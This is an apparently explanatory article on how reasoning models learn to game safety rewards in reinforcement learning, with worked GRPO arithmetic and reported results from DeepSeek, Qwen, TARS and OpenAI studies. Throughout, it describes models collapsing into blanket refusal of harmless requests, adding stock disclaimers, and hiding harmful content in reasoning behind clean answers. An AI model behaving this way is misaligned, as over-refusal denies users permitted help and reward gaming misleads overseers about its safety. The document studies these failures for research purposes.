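# How reasoning models game safety rewards during reinforcement learning

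## How safety rewards enter the training of reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and each update to the model's weights makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the grader can be a simple program that checks the answer. No such program exists for safety, so developers approximate the judgement they care about, usually with another model that rates how harmless an output is. This rating is the safety reward. A model in training can raise it without becoming safer in the way its developers intended, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming.

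Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next word. A rollout is one complete output, made up of a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) followed by a final answer for the user. Joint training uses both safety prompts and reasoning or helpfulness prompts to train the same policy in the same run.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on reasoning, helpfulness and safety rewards in the same reinforcement-learning stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that this stage, the last one, ran for 1,700 steps. Answers to mathematics, coding and logic prompts were rewarded by fixed rules. General prompts came in only for the final 400 steps and were divided into a helpfulness set and a safety set, each with its own reward. The company kept this period short because it had found that training for more steps on a model-based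 preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, introduced. A step starts from a prompt, say a request for instructions for a Molotov cocktail. The policy generates a group of rollouts for that one prompt: 16 of them in DeepSeek-R1, eight in the safety experiments of Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. A grader gives each rollout a reward r. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage A, which measures how the rollout did against its own group:

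A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the grader gives 1 for a safe rollout and 0 for an unsafe one, and six of eight rollouts are safe. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and each unsafe one about −1.73. If only one of the eight is safe, its advantage is about +2.65. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, even when that success is a shortcut that appeared by chance in one rollout.

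The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout if the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move these probabilities. In the plain version of GRPO, every token in a rollout, including those in the reasoning trace, gets the same advantage, no matter which part of the rollout the grader scored.

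Because the advantage is relative, a group in which every rollout has the same reward teaches the policy nothing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, work out how often this happens. If a policy answers a prompt safely with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe responses is 99% when the probability p of a safe response is one half, and under 8% when p is 0.99. Chen and colleagues worry mostly about prompts where p is near zero. In their preliminary runs, half the groups of eight were entirely unsafe, so those groups gave the policy no direction toward safety. The researchers treat all-safe groups as prompts on which training has finished. For gaming, though, the all-safe groups look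 more troubling. Eight identical refusals and eight careful, useful answers both produce advantages of zero, so once a bad habit satisfies the grader every time, the safety reward no longer corrects it.

The formula causes a different problem with graders that give finer scores. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a tiny difference in scores into a full-strength training signal. If four rollouts score 0.80 and four score 0.81, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. If the grader slightly favours some turn of phrase, and the rollouts differ in little else, the policy learns to use that phrase.

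The last ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy at the start of training. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible outputs, and a coefficient β sets its weight. *DeepSeekMath* describes such a penalty as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model. How much it guards depends on β and the choice of reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, while DeepSeek-R1's first stage and the experiments of Kim and colleagues used 0.001. During R1's first stage, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only the drift since the last replacement.

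Arithmetic, rather than experiment, suggests that a small KL penalty does little to stop a policy from settling into something it was already inclined to do. If the starting model shows a habit in half its outputs to a prompt, showing it in every output gives a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.7. With a β of 0.001, the resulting penalty is less than a thousandth, while advantages are around one.

### Why a safety reward is easier to satisfy

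For mathematics problems, DeepSeek required the model to put its final answer in a specified place, and a program compared it with the known solution. Very few outputs pass this check, and a policy that gave the same number to every question would receive almost no reward. The only dependable way to raise the reward across thousands of problems is therefore to get better at solving them, or at least at reaching the right number, since the rule does not check the working.

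A safety reward penalises a comparatively small set of harmful outputs and accepts nearly everything else, so it gives the policy no guidance on which harmless output to produce. Kim and colleagues note that a flat refusal, the remark that cocktails are sweet, and a blank response to the Molotov cocktail request would all count as harmless. They mention the irrelevant and blank responses only as possibilities, but their training on harmful prompts alone did produce refusals, the easiest safe output. A single fixed sentence can earn full marks on every harmful prompt in the training set, which no fixed sentence can do in mathematics.

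Safety scores are also hard to verify. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains tool-using agents with GRPO, notes that safety in such tasks often lacks objective ground-truth labels, so it relies on automated evaluators. DeepSeek declined to use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. It still used one for harmlessness because it had no rule that could score it.

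### Where the reward comes from, and what it covers

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, distinguishes human feedback from automated feedback, whose sources include trained models and predefined rules. Safety training uses three kinds of automated grader.

A guard model is a classifier trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Kim and colleagues used a moderation service that returns a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 for each of several topics, such as harassment, hate and violence. If the highest score was below 0.1, the rollout earned the full reward of 1. Otherwise it earned 1 minus that score. The threshold was meant to leave the policy room to explore, but it also gives all rollouts that score below 0.1 the same reward. DeepSeek trained a similar safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under the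 company's guidelines. Chen and colleagues used a general reward model that rates safety, utility and honesty separately, which is similar to a guard model but not strictly a classifier.

A judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that tells it how to score outputs. It may write a critique before scoring. Developers can change what it rewards by changing the prompt, but the model's own biases also affect its scores. DeepSeek used a judge indirectly, to produce training data for its helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses four times, in random order, and the company kept the pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of winners and losers across the dataset. It then trained the reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs. These precautions address two known biases in such comparisons, in which a judge can favor a response for its position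 in the prompt or for its length. Any bias that developers overlooked would still pass into the trained model.

A rule-based grader scores an output against written rules, by matching patterns in the text or having a model check each rule. The simplest graders check only the format. Kim and colleagues multiplied the safety reward by a format score of 0 or 1, so a rollout without properly marked reasoning received zero reward even if its content was harmless.

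These graders also differ in how much of the rollout they cover. Kim and colleagues computed the safety reward from the final answer only. DeepSeek's safety reward model evaluated the reasoning trace as well, to catch harmful content there, while its helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also scored both the trace and the answer. An answer-only reward still changes the trace, because all the tokens share one advantage, even though the trace itself is not scored.

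### What counts as gaming

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define reward hacking as exploiting flaws in a reward function or task specification, using shortcuts that raise the reward without completing the intended task. Gaming raises the reward that the grader measures through behaviour that does not serve the designers' goal. The policy need not intend this, because the update reinforces whatever behaviour scored well.

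Over-optimisation is a narrower term than reward gaming. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses it for a regime in which a higher measured reward goes with a strictly lower true reward. A policy that scores better by adding a pointless warning to each answer is gaming its reward even if its answers are no more dangerous than before, but it is over-optimising in this sense only if the answers get worse.

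Researchers cannot measure the intended goal directly, so they approximate it with human raters, separate benchmarks, or a held-out judge, which is a judge or guard model that gave no reward during training. These measures are proxies too. A gap between the reward and the held-out judge's scores is evidence of gaming. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that no gaming occurred, because both graders can miss the same failures.

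An unwelcome refusal can result from a trade-off the developer accepted rather than from gaming. Kim and colleagues trained policies on five mixtures of prompts, with the share of harmful prompts ranging from 10% to 90%. Policies trained on a larger share of harmful prompts were safer but also refused more harmless requests. A developer who knows this and picks the 90% mixture has accepted the extra refusals, even if the trade-off is a poor one.

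One way to tell whether extra refusals are a shortcut or necessary for safety is to check whether a model can become about as safe without them. When Chen and colleagues applied plain GRPO to an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 52.3% to 18.8%. Refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. Their modified method ended at 20.9% on HarmBench with over-refusal at the original 0.4%, and it did better than plain GRPO on the two other sets of harmful prompts. These results suggest that most of the extra refusals were a shortcut. However, the modified method also trains on examples of safe responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Two Qwen3 models trained with plain GRPO also refused at most 2% of the harmless prompts, so the effect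 is not universal.

Every guard model mislabels some outputs. If it passes one harmful answer in twenty, and the errors are unrelated to anything the policy can vary, they add noise to the advantages and slow learning. If the answers it passes are instead the harmful ones that open with an apology, the policy can produce more of those, and training will favour them. The initial error rate may be the same in both cases, so a guard model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a rather poor guide to how reliable it will be as a reward.

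### Over-optimised reward models, before 2025 and since

The underlying idea is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trace the law to work by Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975, and present over-optimising reward models as a special case of reward hacking.

Their experiment used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and optimised policies against a proxy, a second reward model that stood in for the gold one. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising. Its gold score also rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then peaked and fell. The early stretch of training was therefore sound, but the proxy score did not show when it stopped being so. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out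 that the "ground truth" in this setup was itself a model, a simplification that carries over to any inference about deployed systems.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that Rafailov and colleagues (2024) saw the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem. The survey by Liu and colleagues collects other cases. Models trained on human feedback inflated the length of their responses, agreed with views that users had already expressed, and became more persuasive, so that human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. Models rewarded for individual steps of mathematical reasoning added correct but unnecessary steps, or cut their solutions to very few steps, with no gain in accuracy. Combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

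Those results come mostly from work on helpfulness and mathematics. They make it likely that reasoning models will also game safety rewards, but they do not show which shortcuts a model will learn when the reward is for harmlessness. Four possibilities recur. The policy may refuse regardless of what the prompt asks. It may add stock disclaimers and apologies that raise the score without protecting anyone. It may drift toward the lengths and styles that a particular judge rates highly. Or it may give a clean final answer after a reasoning trace that contains the harmful material.

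## Blanket refusal under a safety reward

Most chat models already refuse some harmful requests before further safety training, so refusals appear in the sampled rollouts without much exploration. These refusals are short, vary little between prompts, and contain almost nothing a grader could penalize.

A careful answer is more likely to be graded unsafe than a refusal. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed. A good answer names the combinations to avoid and explains what to do after an accident, but a grader will sometimes label it unsafe because it mentions chemicals and poisoning in one paragraph. If the grader passes every refusal but only 95% of careful answers, refusals get an average reward of 1 and careful answers get 0.95. When the reward covers only harmlessness, a careful answer's usefulness can't make up the difference. The policy then does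 best by refusing every time, unless it can learn which careful answers always pass, and those may well be the blandest ones.

### One group of eight rollouts under two rewards

The table compares two rewards on eight hypothetical rollouts for the question about cleaners: four refusals, two careful answers and two unsafe ones. One reward depends only on safety, while the hybrid also rewards helpfulness and penalises refusals. The hybrid values follow a scheme that the Qwen developers tested, with an assumed helpfulness score of 2 for the careful answers.

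| Rollouts | Safety-only reward | Advantage | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 refusals | 1 | +0.58 | −5 | −0.12 |
| 2 careful answers | 1 | +0.58 | +2 | +1.52 |
| 2 unsafe answers | 0 | −1.73 | −10 | −1.29 |

The safety-only rewards make the policy less likely to give unsafe answers, but they score careful answers and refusals equally. The update probably still favours refusals, because the group contains four of them and only two careful answers. The refusals also share most of their wording, so the update raises the probability of the same few sentences four times, while the two careful answers have less text in common. This is an inference from how the update works, and nobody measured it here.

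A single grading mistake breaks the tie. If the grader flags one of the two careful answers, the mean falls to 0.625 and the standard deviation rises to 0.48. The refusals and the careful answer that passed each get an advantage of +0.77, while the flagged answer gets −1.29, so the careful answers average −0.26.

Under the hybrid reward the mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation about 4.27, so a refusal is slightly worse than the average rollout and a careful answer is much better. The two rewards differ more once a policy has nearly collapsed into refusing. In a group of seven refusals and one careful answer, the safety-only reward gives every rollout 1, so the policy learns nothing from the group, while the hybrid reward gives the careful answer an advantage of +2.65. The policy can recover this way only if it samples a careful answer. In a group of four refusals and four unsafe answers,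 the refusals get an advantage of +1 under either reward, because the advantage only compares rollouts within the group.

### Qwen3-4B with and without a penalty for refusing

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares these two kinds of reward on the same model. Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models from Alibaba that label a response as safe, controversial or unsafe, and also label whether it is a refusal. The team used the 4-billion-parameter version to grade responses from Qwen3-4B, which can answer with a reasoning trace (thinking mode) or without one.

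Under the guard-only reward, a rollout earned 1 if the guard labelled both the reasoning trace and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A controversial label counted as not safe. The hybrid reward added a preference model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, which scores how helpful an answer is. With w as that score, the reward was:

- min(−10, w) if the trace or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, w) if the answer is a refusal
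- w otherwise

The −5 and −10 are ceilings rather than fixed scores, so a refusal that the preference model rates at −7 keeps that score. The cases apply in order, so a refusal that follows unsafe reasoning gets the harsher ceiling. The formula doesn't specify whether a controversial label counts as unsafe.

The training prompts were all harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes both plain and disguised harmful requests. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt from the starting model and kept only the prompts that drew both safe and unsafe responses. That left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode. The team then trained the model with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a close relative of GRPO.

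For the evaluation, the team replaced its own guard with two held-out judges: Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a much larger general model prompted to assess safety, and WildGuard, an older guard model that also classified refusals. The table gives percentages. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on open-ended requests, AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

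| Policy | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 53.1 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 51.2 |
| Non-thinking, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 42.0 |
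| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 40.8 |

Rewarding only safety made the model go from refusing occasionally to refusing almost every query. The Qwen Team had anticipated that a policy trained only for safety might learn to refuse everything, and designed the hybrid reward for that reason. Grading the reasoning trace as well as the answer did not prevent the blanket refusals, because a refusal with harmless reasoning passes both checks.

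The two judges' scores differ by 12 to 14 points after the hybrid run, but they already differed by 15 to 17 points before training. The gap is therefore not evidence that the policy learned to game WildGuard while failing to satisfy the stricter Qwen judge. The scores are closest for the guard-only policy, at 99.7% and 100%, presumably because refusals leave little room for disagreement.

### Which prompts the refusal rate covers

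The test set, also from WildJailbreak, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The Qwen Team describes the refusal rate as the model's tendency to refuse user requests, but does not say whether it covers the harmful prompts, the benign prompts or both. This matters because refusing 95% of harmful requests is a different failure from refusing 95% of all requests.

If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, 95.2% is about 2,104 refusals. At most 2,000 of those can be refusals of harmful prompts, so the thinking-mode policy must have refused at least 104 of the 210 benign prompts, or about half. The same calculation for non-thinking mode gives at least 135, or 64%. If the rate covers only harmful prompts, it doesn't show how often the policy refused benign ones. A rate over the benign prompts alone seems unlikely, because no whole number of refusals out of 210 rounds to 6.5% (13 gives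 6.2% and 14 gives 6.7%), though averaging over several samples per prompt could produce that figure.

On either of the likelier readings, the hybrid result is odd, because nine in ten test prompts are harmful, yet the policy refuses only about 6% of the time and WildGuard rates 97% or more of its responses safe. The policy must therefore answer most harmful prompts with something that WildGuard counts as neither a refusal nor harmful, perhaps a warning followed by a legal alternative. The Qwen judge rates 14% to 17% of the hybrid policy's responses as not safe, against 0.3% for the guard-only policy. Some of the recovered willingness to answer may therefore have made the policy less safe, and graders that reward partial help can make this loss of safety worse.

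The refusal penalty also depends on a classifier that makes mistakes. On WildGuardTest, a labelled test set, the 4-billion-parameter guard detected 98.4% of refusals, but only 83.3% of the responses it flagged were refusals. At that precision, roughly one penalty in six would fall on a response that is not a refusal, possibly the kind of cautious answer the developers wanted. A policy could also, in principle, learn to refuse in words that the classifier does not recognise.

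The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the refusal penalty, because the hybrid reward added a helpfulness score at the same time. The preference model might have ranked most refusals below useful answers even without the −5 ceiling. A run with the helpfulness score but no ceiling would show how much the ceiling contributes.

The collapse did not show up in competition mathematics. In thinking mode, the guard-only policy scored 66.3% on AIME, slightly above the starting model, and it lost less on GPQA than the hybrid policy did. The policy evidently learned to refuse requests that resemble its training prompts, which algebra problems do not. Arena-Hard was the only general benchmark that fell in both modes under the guard-only reward and rose in both under the hybrid, and the guard-only losses were just 1 and 2 points. A developer who tracked only safety and mathematics during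 training would have seen no reason to reject the guard-only policy.

### Harmful prompts alone, then harmless prompts added

A smaller model also learned blanket refusal under a different grader. Kim and colleagues developed their recipe, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), after a first attempt failed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers, covering 1,000 harmful prompts, which taught the model to reason before answering. In early runs, they then applied reinforcement learning to harmful prompts only, rewarding harmlessness. The reward quickly reached its ceiling and response length collapsed, whereas in mathematics better performance tends to come with longer outputs.

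Of the listed useless outputs (refusals, unrelated answers and blanks), training produced refusals, which spread to harmless prompts. For example, one XSTest prompt is about how to shoot a goal in football. The policy's reasoning trace includes the possibility that the user might want to injure another player and ends with the conclusion that instructions would be risky. The final answer promotes respectful interactions, praises football and invites further questions, but doesn't explain how to shoot. It never explicitly declines the request, so a detector that looks for apologies would miss it.

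Kim and colleagues trace the collapse to the warm-up. The policy converged on the shortest kind of reasoning in the warm-up data. When that data included examples with empty reasoning traces, the policy stopped reasoning entirely and answered the football question with a one-line apology. This fits how GRPO works, since it can only reinforce what the policy samples. An easy precaution is to remove empty traces from the warm-up data, as the final recipe does.

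A model trained with a safety reward may also produce unrelated or garbled output, though the example here comes from a different kind of training. Kim and colleagues retrained a Mistral model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. The retrained model had a high refusal rate on harmless prompts because it had learned to produce gibberish.

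TARS mainly addresses blanket refusal by changing the prompts. Harmful prompts keep the safety reward, while harmless ones get a separate reward from a general preference model. This reward measures whether the answer does what the user asked and is mapped to a value between 0 and 1. Half of the harmless prompts are ordinary instructions. The other half come from OR-Bench, whose creators rewrote harmful prompts into benign ones that still look toxic. Reflexively refusing these ambiguous prompts now lowers the model's reward.

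A simple calculation shows why this should help on prompts at neither extreme. The policy receives only the prompt, with no indication of which grader will score it. Suppose that, among prompts that look alike, a share h goes to the safety grader and the rest to the helpfulness grader. The safety grader passes every refusal and 90% of careful answers, while the helpfulness grader gives refusals 0.2 and good answers 0.8. Refusing then scores h + 0.2(1 − h) on average, and answering carefully scores 0.9h + 0.8(1 − h), so answering scores higher as long as h is below about 86%. When training uses only harmful prompts, h is 100% even for prompts that look like questions about football, so refusing always scores higher. These scores are invented, but with any others the threshold would still fall as the safety grader flagged more careful answers, and the training set would need more harmless lookalikes.

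Kim and colleagues tested several parts of the recipe separately.

- **Ambiguous prompts.** Adding them reduced refusals while safety held up, in the mixtures with 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts.
- **Share of harmless prompts.** Reasoning traces became longer as the share of harmless prompts rose.
- **Strength of the warm-up.** A heavier warm-up, with six epochs instead of three and a higher learning rate, made the model's outputs less varied. Reinforcement learning from that starting point reached a narrower range of trade-offs between safety and refusal.
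- **Reward on harmful prompts.** Using the general preference model in place of the safety reward gave almost the same trade-off curve as adding harmless prompts. Combining both changes gave an equivalent curve too.

The test of the reward on harmful prompts weakens one of the paper's claims. The paper claims that separate rewards give a better trade-off than one preference reward, but the ablation shows a similar trade-off curve with a wider span. A developer can therefore choose a safer point on the curve by accepting more refusals, which gives more control but not clearly a better policy. The same result suggests that developers can make refusals less rewarding either through the reward on harmful prompts, as in Qwen's hybrid, or by adding other prompts.

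Kim and colleagues provide firmer evidence on over-refusal than the Qwen experiment, because they measured it on XSTest's harmless prompts. They measured safety as the share of HarmBench attacks that failed, averaged over four attack methods. TARS gave a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal than supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, or the same reinforcement learning without reasoning traces. The TARS policy trained on equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts also varied the length of its reasoning with the request, from about 290 tokens for hate speech to about 457 for advice that requires a qualified professional, which a policy with one stock refusal would be unlikely to do. These results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2,000 training prompts, which is very small by current standards.

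### Do tied rewards explain sudden switches?

In the worked example, a refusal and a careful answer earned the same reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how such ties affect a policy in general. It treats writing as a series of choices, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The value of an action is the total reward still available after it, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1.

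If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), so values respond smoothly. But the optimal policy picks the action with the highest value, and where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only optimal action. A policy that always picks one of the tied actions can then switch abruptly to the other. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over m tied actions moves to a single one, shifting (m − 1)/m of its probability, which is at least half, however small the reward change.

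With a flawless grader, refusing and answering carefully are both optimal. If the grader consistently marks careful answers down by any amount, even a thousandth of a point, only refusing is optimal. A bias too small to show up in a guard model's accuracy figures could therefore determine whether training produces a useful policy or a useless one. Xu proves that a policy can be optimal for an incomplete reward and strictly worse for the complete one. Blanket refusal is an example if the incomplete reward leaves out usefulness.

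The theory explains the observed collapses less well. It compares the best policies for two slightly different rewards and does not describe how training proceeds under one of them. Kim and colleagues saw response length fall sharply during training, while the reward function stayed the same. The Qwen Team compared two rewards, but they were very different. Once a grader marks careful answers down, they no longer tie with refusals, and refusal becomes the unique optimum, which is the stable case in Xu's analysis. Ordinary optimisation of a slightly biased reward is therefore enough to produce blanket refusal without any cliff.

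A direct test would change the reward in small steps, for example by gradually raising a bonus for useful answers, and look for a sudden change in the refusal rate. The closest evidence in these experiments is TARS's comparison of five prompt mixtures, in which refusals increased with the share of harmful prompts. The increase seems gradual, although five mixtures are too few to rule out a sudden change between two of them.

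The KL penalty gives a reason to expect the refusal rate to rise gradually as the reward increasingly favours refusing. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker that selects, among equally good policies, the one closest to the starting model. If the starting model refuses a prompt as often as it answers carefully, and both earn exactly the same reward, that ratio stays the same. If careful answers consistently score lower by an amount d, and each whole rollout is treated as a single choice, the standard solution for a KL-penalised reward multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(d/β). For a d of 0.005 and the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the odds rise by 13%. With the β of 0.001 that Kim and colleagues used, they rise about 148-fold. GRPO makes the rise steeper still, because it divides reward differences by the standard deviation of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 that is never more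 than 0.5, so every difference at least doubles. The refusal rate therefore changes continuously with d in theory, but at the weak penalties common in reasoning training the change would look almost abrupt.

Xu proves that a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices, also restores continuity. If the bonus has weight α, changing the reward by ε shifts at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)) of the policy's probability at any step. However, the bonus also keeps some probability on worse choices. Under a safety reward these include unsafe answers, which limits how far a developer can raise α to prevent blanket refusal.

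### Safer models that keep their reasoning

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) report what looks like a much better outcome. They trained several reasoning models on the prompts of STAR-1, a safety dataset, using the REINFORCE++ algorithm and rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general preference model. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.26 to 0.66 on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench and from 0.37 to 0.78 on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 46.3% to 49.5%, and it improved slightly on the other three reasoning tests. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.40 to 0.58 on AIR-Bench, with small gains or no change in mathematics and a drop of about one point on GPQA.

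These results show that reinforcement learning on safety prompts does not have to damage reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset did somewhat worse, scoring 0.59 on AIR-Bench for the distilled model and losing 1.7 points on GPQA. But the results do not show that the policies avoided over-refusal, because none of the six benchmarks contains harmless requests that merely look harmful, which XSTest was built to supply. On AIR-Bench, GPT-4o judges how often a model refuses requests in 314 categories of risk, and a higher refusal rate counts as safer, so a policy that refused everything would get a perfect score. AttaQ also consists of adversarial questions, and the other four benchmarks test mathematics and science.

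Intact reasoning does not rule out blanket refusal either, since Qwen's guard-only policy kept its AIME score while refusing 95% of the time. The two policies' AIR-Bench scores of 0.66 and 0.58 are evidence against refusal on that scale, because each policy still did not refuse at least a third of the risky requests. But they could still be refusing many harmless questions about medicines, weapons or crime while answering some harmful ones.

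Jia and colleagues also made each model follow the same reasoning traces, written by the starting model, and measured its uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where reasoning often changes direction. Reinforcement learning cut the average entropy at these words from 0.24 to 0.09 bits on AttaQ prompts, but only from 3.12 to 3.00 on AIME problems. They conclude that training suppresses unsafe exploration and preserves useful exploration. However, a model that had learned to decide early to refuse any prompt that looks dangerous could produce the same pattern. Measuring entropy on harmless prompts that look dangerous would distinguish the two explanations, but Jia and colleagues did not include any.

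The reward also differs. A general preference model can favour a helpful response over a refusal, so these experiments did not test what happens when only harmlessness is rewarded. But a broader reward does not always prevent over-refusal. Chen and colleagues used a reward model that also rated utility, and over-refusal still rose sharply in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, though not in two Qwen3 models. Jia and colleagues trained one model from each of these families, so over-refusal may or may not have risen in their experiments.

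## Graders that follow written rules, and their shortcuts

A guard model gives each response a single label, so a refusal and a careful answer can earn the same score. Developers can instead list what a good response contains, check each item separately and combine the results. This gives the policy more guidance about which harmless response to produce, but also more conditions that it can satisfy literally without fulfilling their purpose.

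### From a policy document to a score

OpenAI described a detailed version of this approach for chat models in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), before most developers had turned to reasoning models. The method starts from two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories, such as kinds of hate speech or criminal advice, and a behaviour policy assigns one of three types of response to each category. A hard refusal briefly apologises and says the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for subjects such as self-harm, acknowledges the user's emotional state but still declines. The third type, compliance, is for ordinary requests and borderline ones, such as classifying hateful text without writing any.

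The researchers split the behaviour policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. Examples are that it contains a short apology, criticises the user, doesn't follow logically from the conversation, or fulfils at least part of the request. Rules then rank combinations of these. In a simplified example, a plain refusal of a harmful request is ideal, a refusal with a lecture is less good, and any compliance is unacceptable. For a request that deserves an answer, failing to comply is unacceptable. The proposition about illogical replies also applies to the remark that cocktails are sweet, which would pass a check for harmlessness alone.

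A language model reads a description of the policy, some examples and the response, and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number φ, and the total reward is a sum:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on how helpful responses are, with no unsafe requests in its data. N is between 18 and 23, depending on the type of response. To set the weights w, the researchers generated several responses to each prompt, for instance an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. They fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked these responses correctly. Without that step, detailed criminal advice could earn a high enough R_helpful to outweigh the rules. The fit covers only the kinds of response the researchers thought to generate, but a policy in training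 may produce others.

Mu and colleagues split the policy up because they had found that language models were more accurate on narrow questions than on a long policy as a whole. Accuracy still depended heavily on the grader's size. On 518 hand-labelled responses, mean accuracy per proposition was 44% for the smallest grader and 68%, 75% and 94% for successively larger ones. If errors were independent, the largest grader would get all five propositions in a five-proposition rule right 72% of the time, and the next largest only 23%.

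The training set of 6,700 conversations included requests that the model should fulfil. Mu and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines safety and usefulness, of 97.1 for the model trained with the rule-based reward and 91.7 for the one trained on human feedback. The two models were comparably safe, but the rule-based one refused far fewer safe prompts. However, a baseline trained only for helpfulness already scored 95.8, so F1 can show only a small advantage for the rules over having no safety reward.

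### Rewarding help within safety limits

The 2024 rules still required the model to refuse whole categories of request. OpenAI's later method, safe-completion training, grades the model's output rather than the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a model that first learns to reason over the written policies through supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning reward then penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity. It also rewards helpfulness, whether direct (doing what the user asked) or indirect (presumably replies such as a safe redirection, or a partial answer without details that someone could act on).

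This changes the value of a bare refusal, which incurs no safety penalty but gives little help. A policy can improve on it by writing something useful and safe. Qwen's hybrid reward serves the same purpose by explicitly penalizing refusals.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained this way, with its earlier reasoning model o3. The paper reports that GPT-5 responded more safely to dual-use prompts (those with both harmless and harmful applications), failed less severely when it did fail, and was substantially more helpful. The new method did better in both human and automated evaluations. The two models differ in many other ways, so the paper's controlled experiments are better evidence of the reward's effect than this comparison.

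If the penalty scales with severity, a slightly unsafe answer that is much more helpful than the safest one may score higher overall, depending on how the developer combines the safety and helpfulness scores.

### Why a sum can reward an unsafe answer

Suppose two rules grade responses to the earlier question about household cleaners. The safety rule gives S = 1 if the response contains nothing forbidden and 0 otherwise. The helpfulness rule gives H, between 0 and 1. The table shows three ways of combining S and H for the same hypothetical group of four refusals, two careful answers and two unsafe answers. GRPO advantages are in brackets. The sum is 0.4S + 0.6H, the product is S × H, and the gate gives H if the response passes the safety rule and −1 if it fails.

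| Rollouts | S | H | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 refusals | 1 | 0.1 | 0.46 (−0.85) | 0.10 (−0.45) | 0.10 (+0.20) |
| 2 careful answers | 1 | 0.7 | 0.82 (+1.60) | 0.70 (+1.71) | 0.70 (+1.18) |
| 2 unsafe answers | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 (+0.10) | 0 (−0.81) | −1 (−1.59) |

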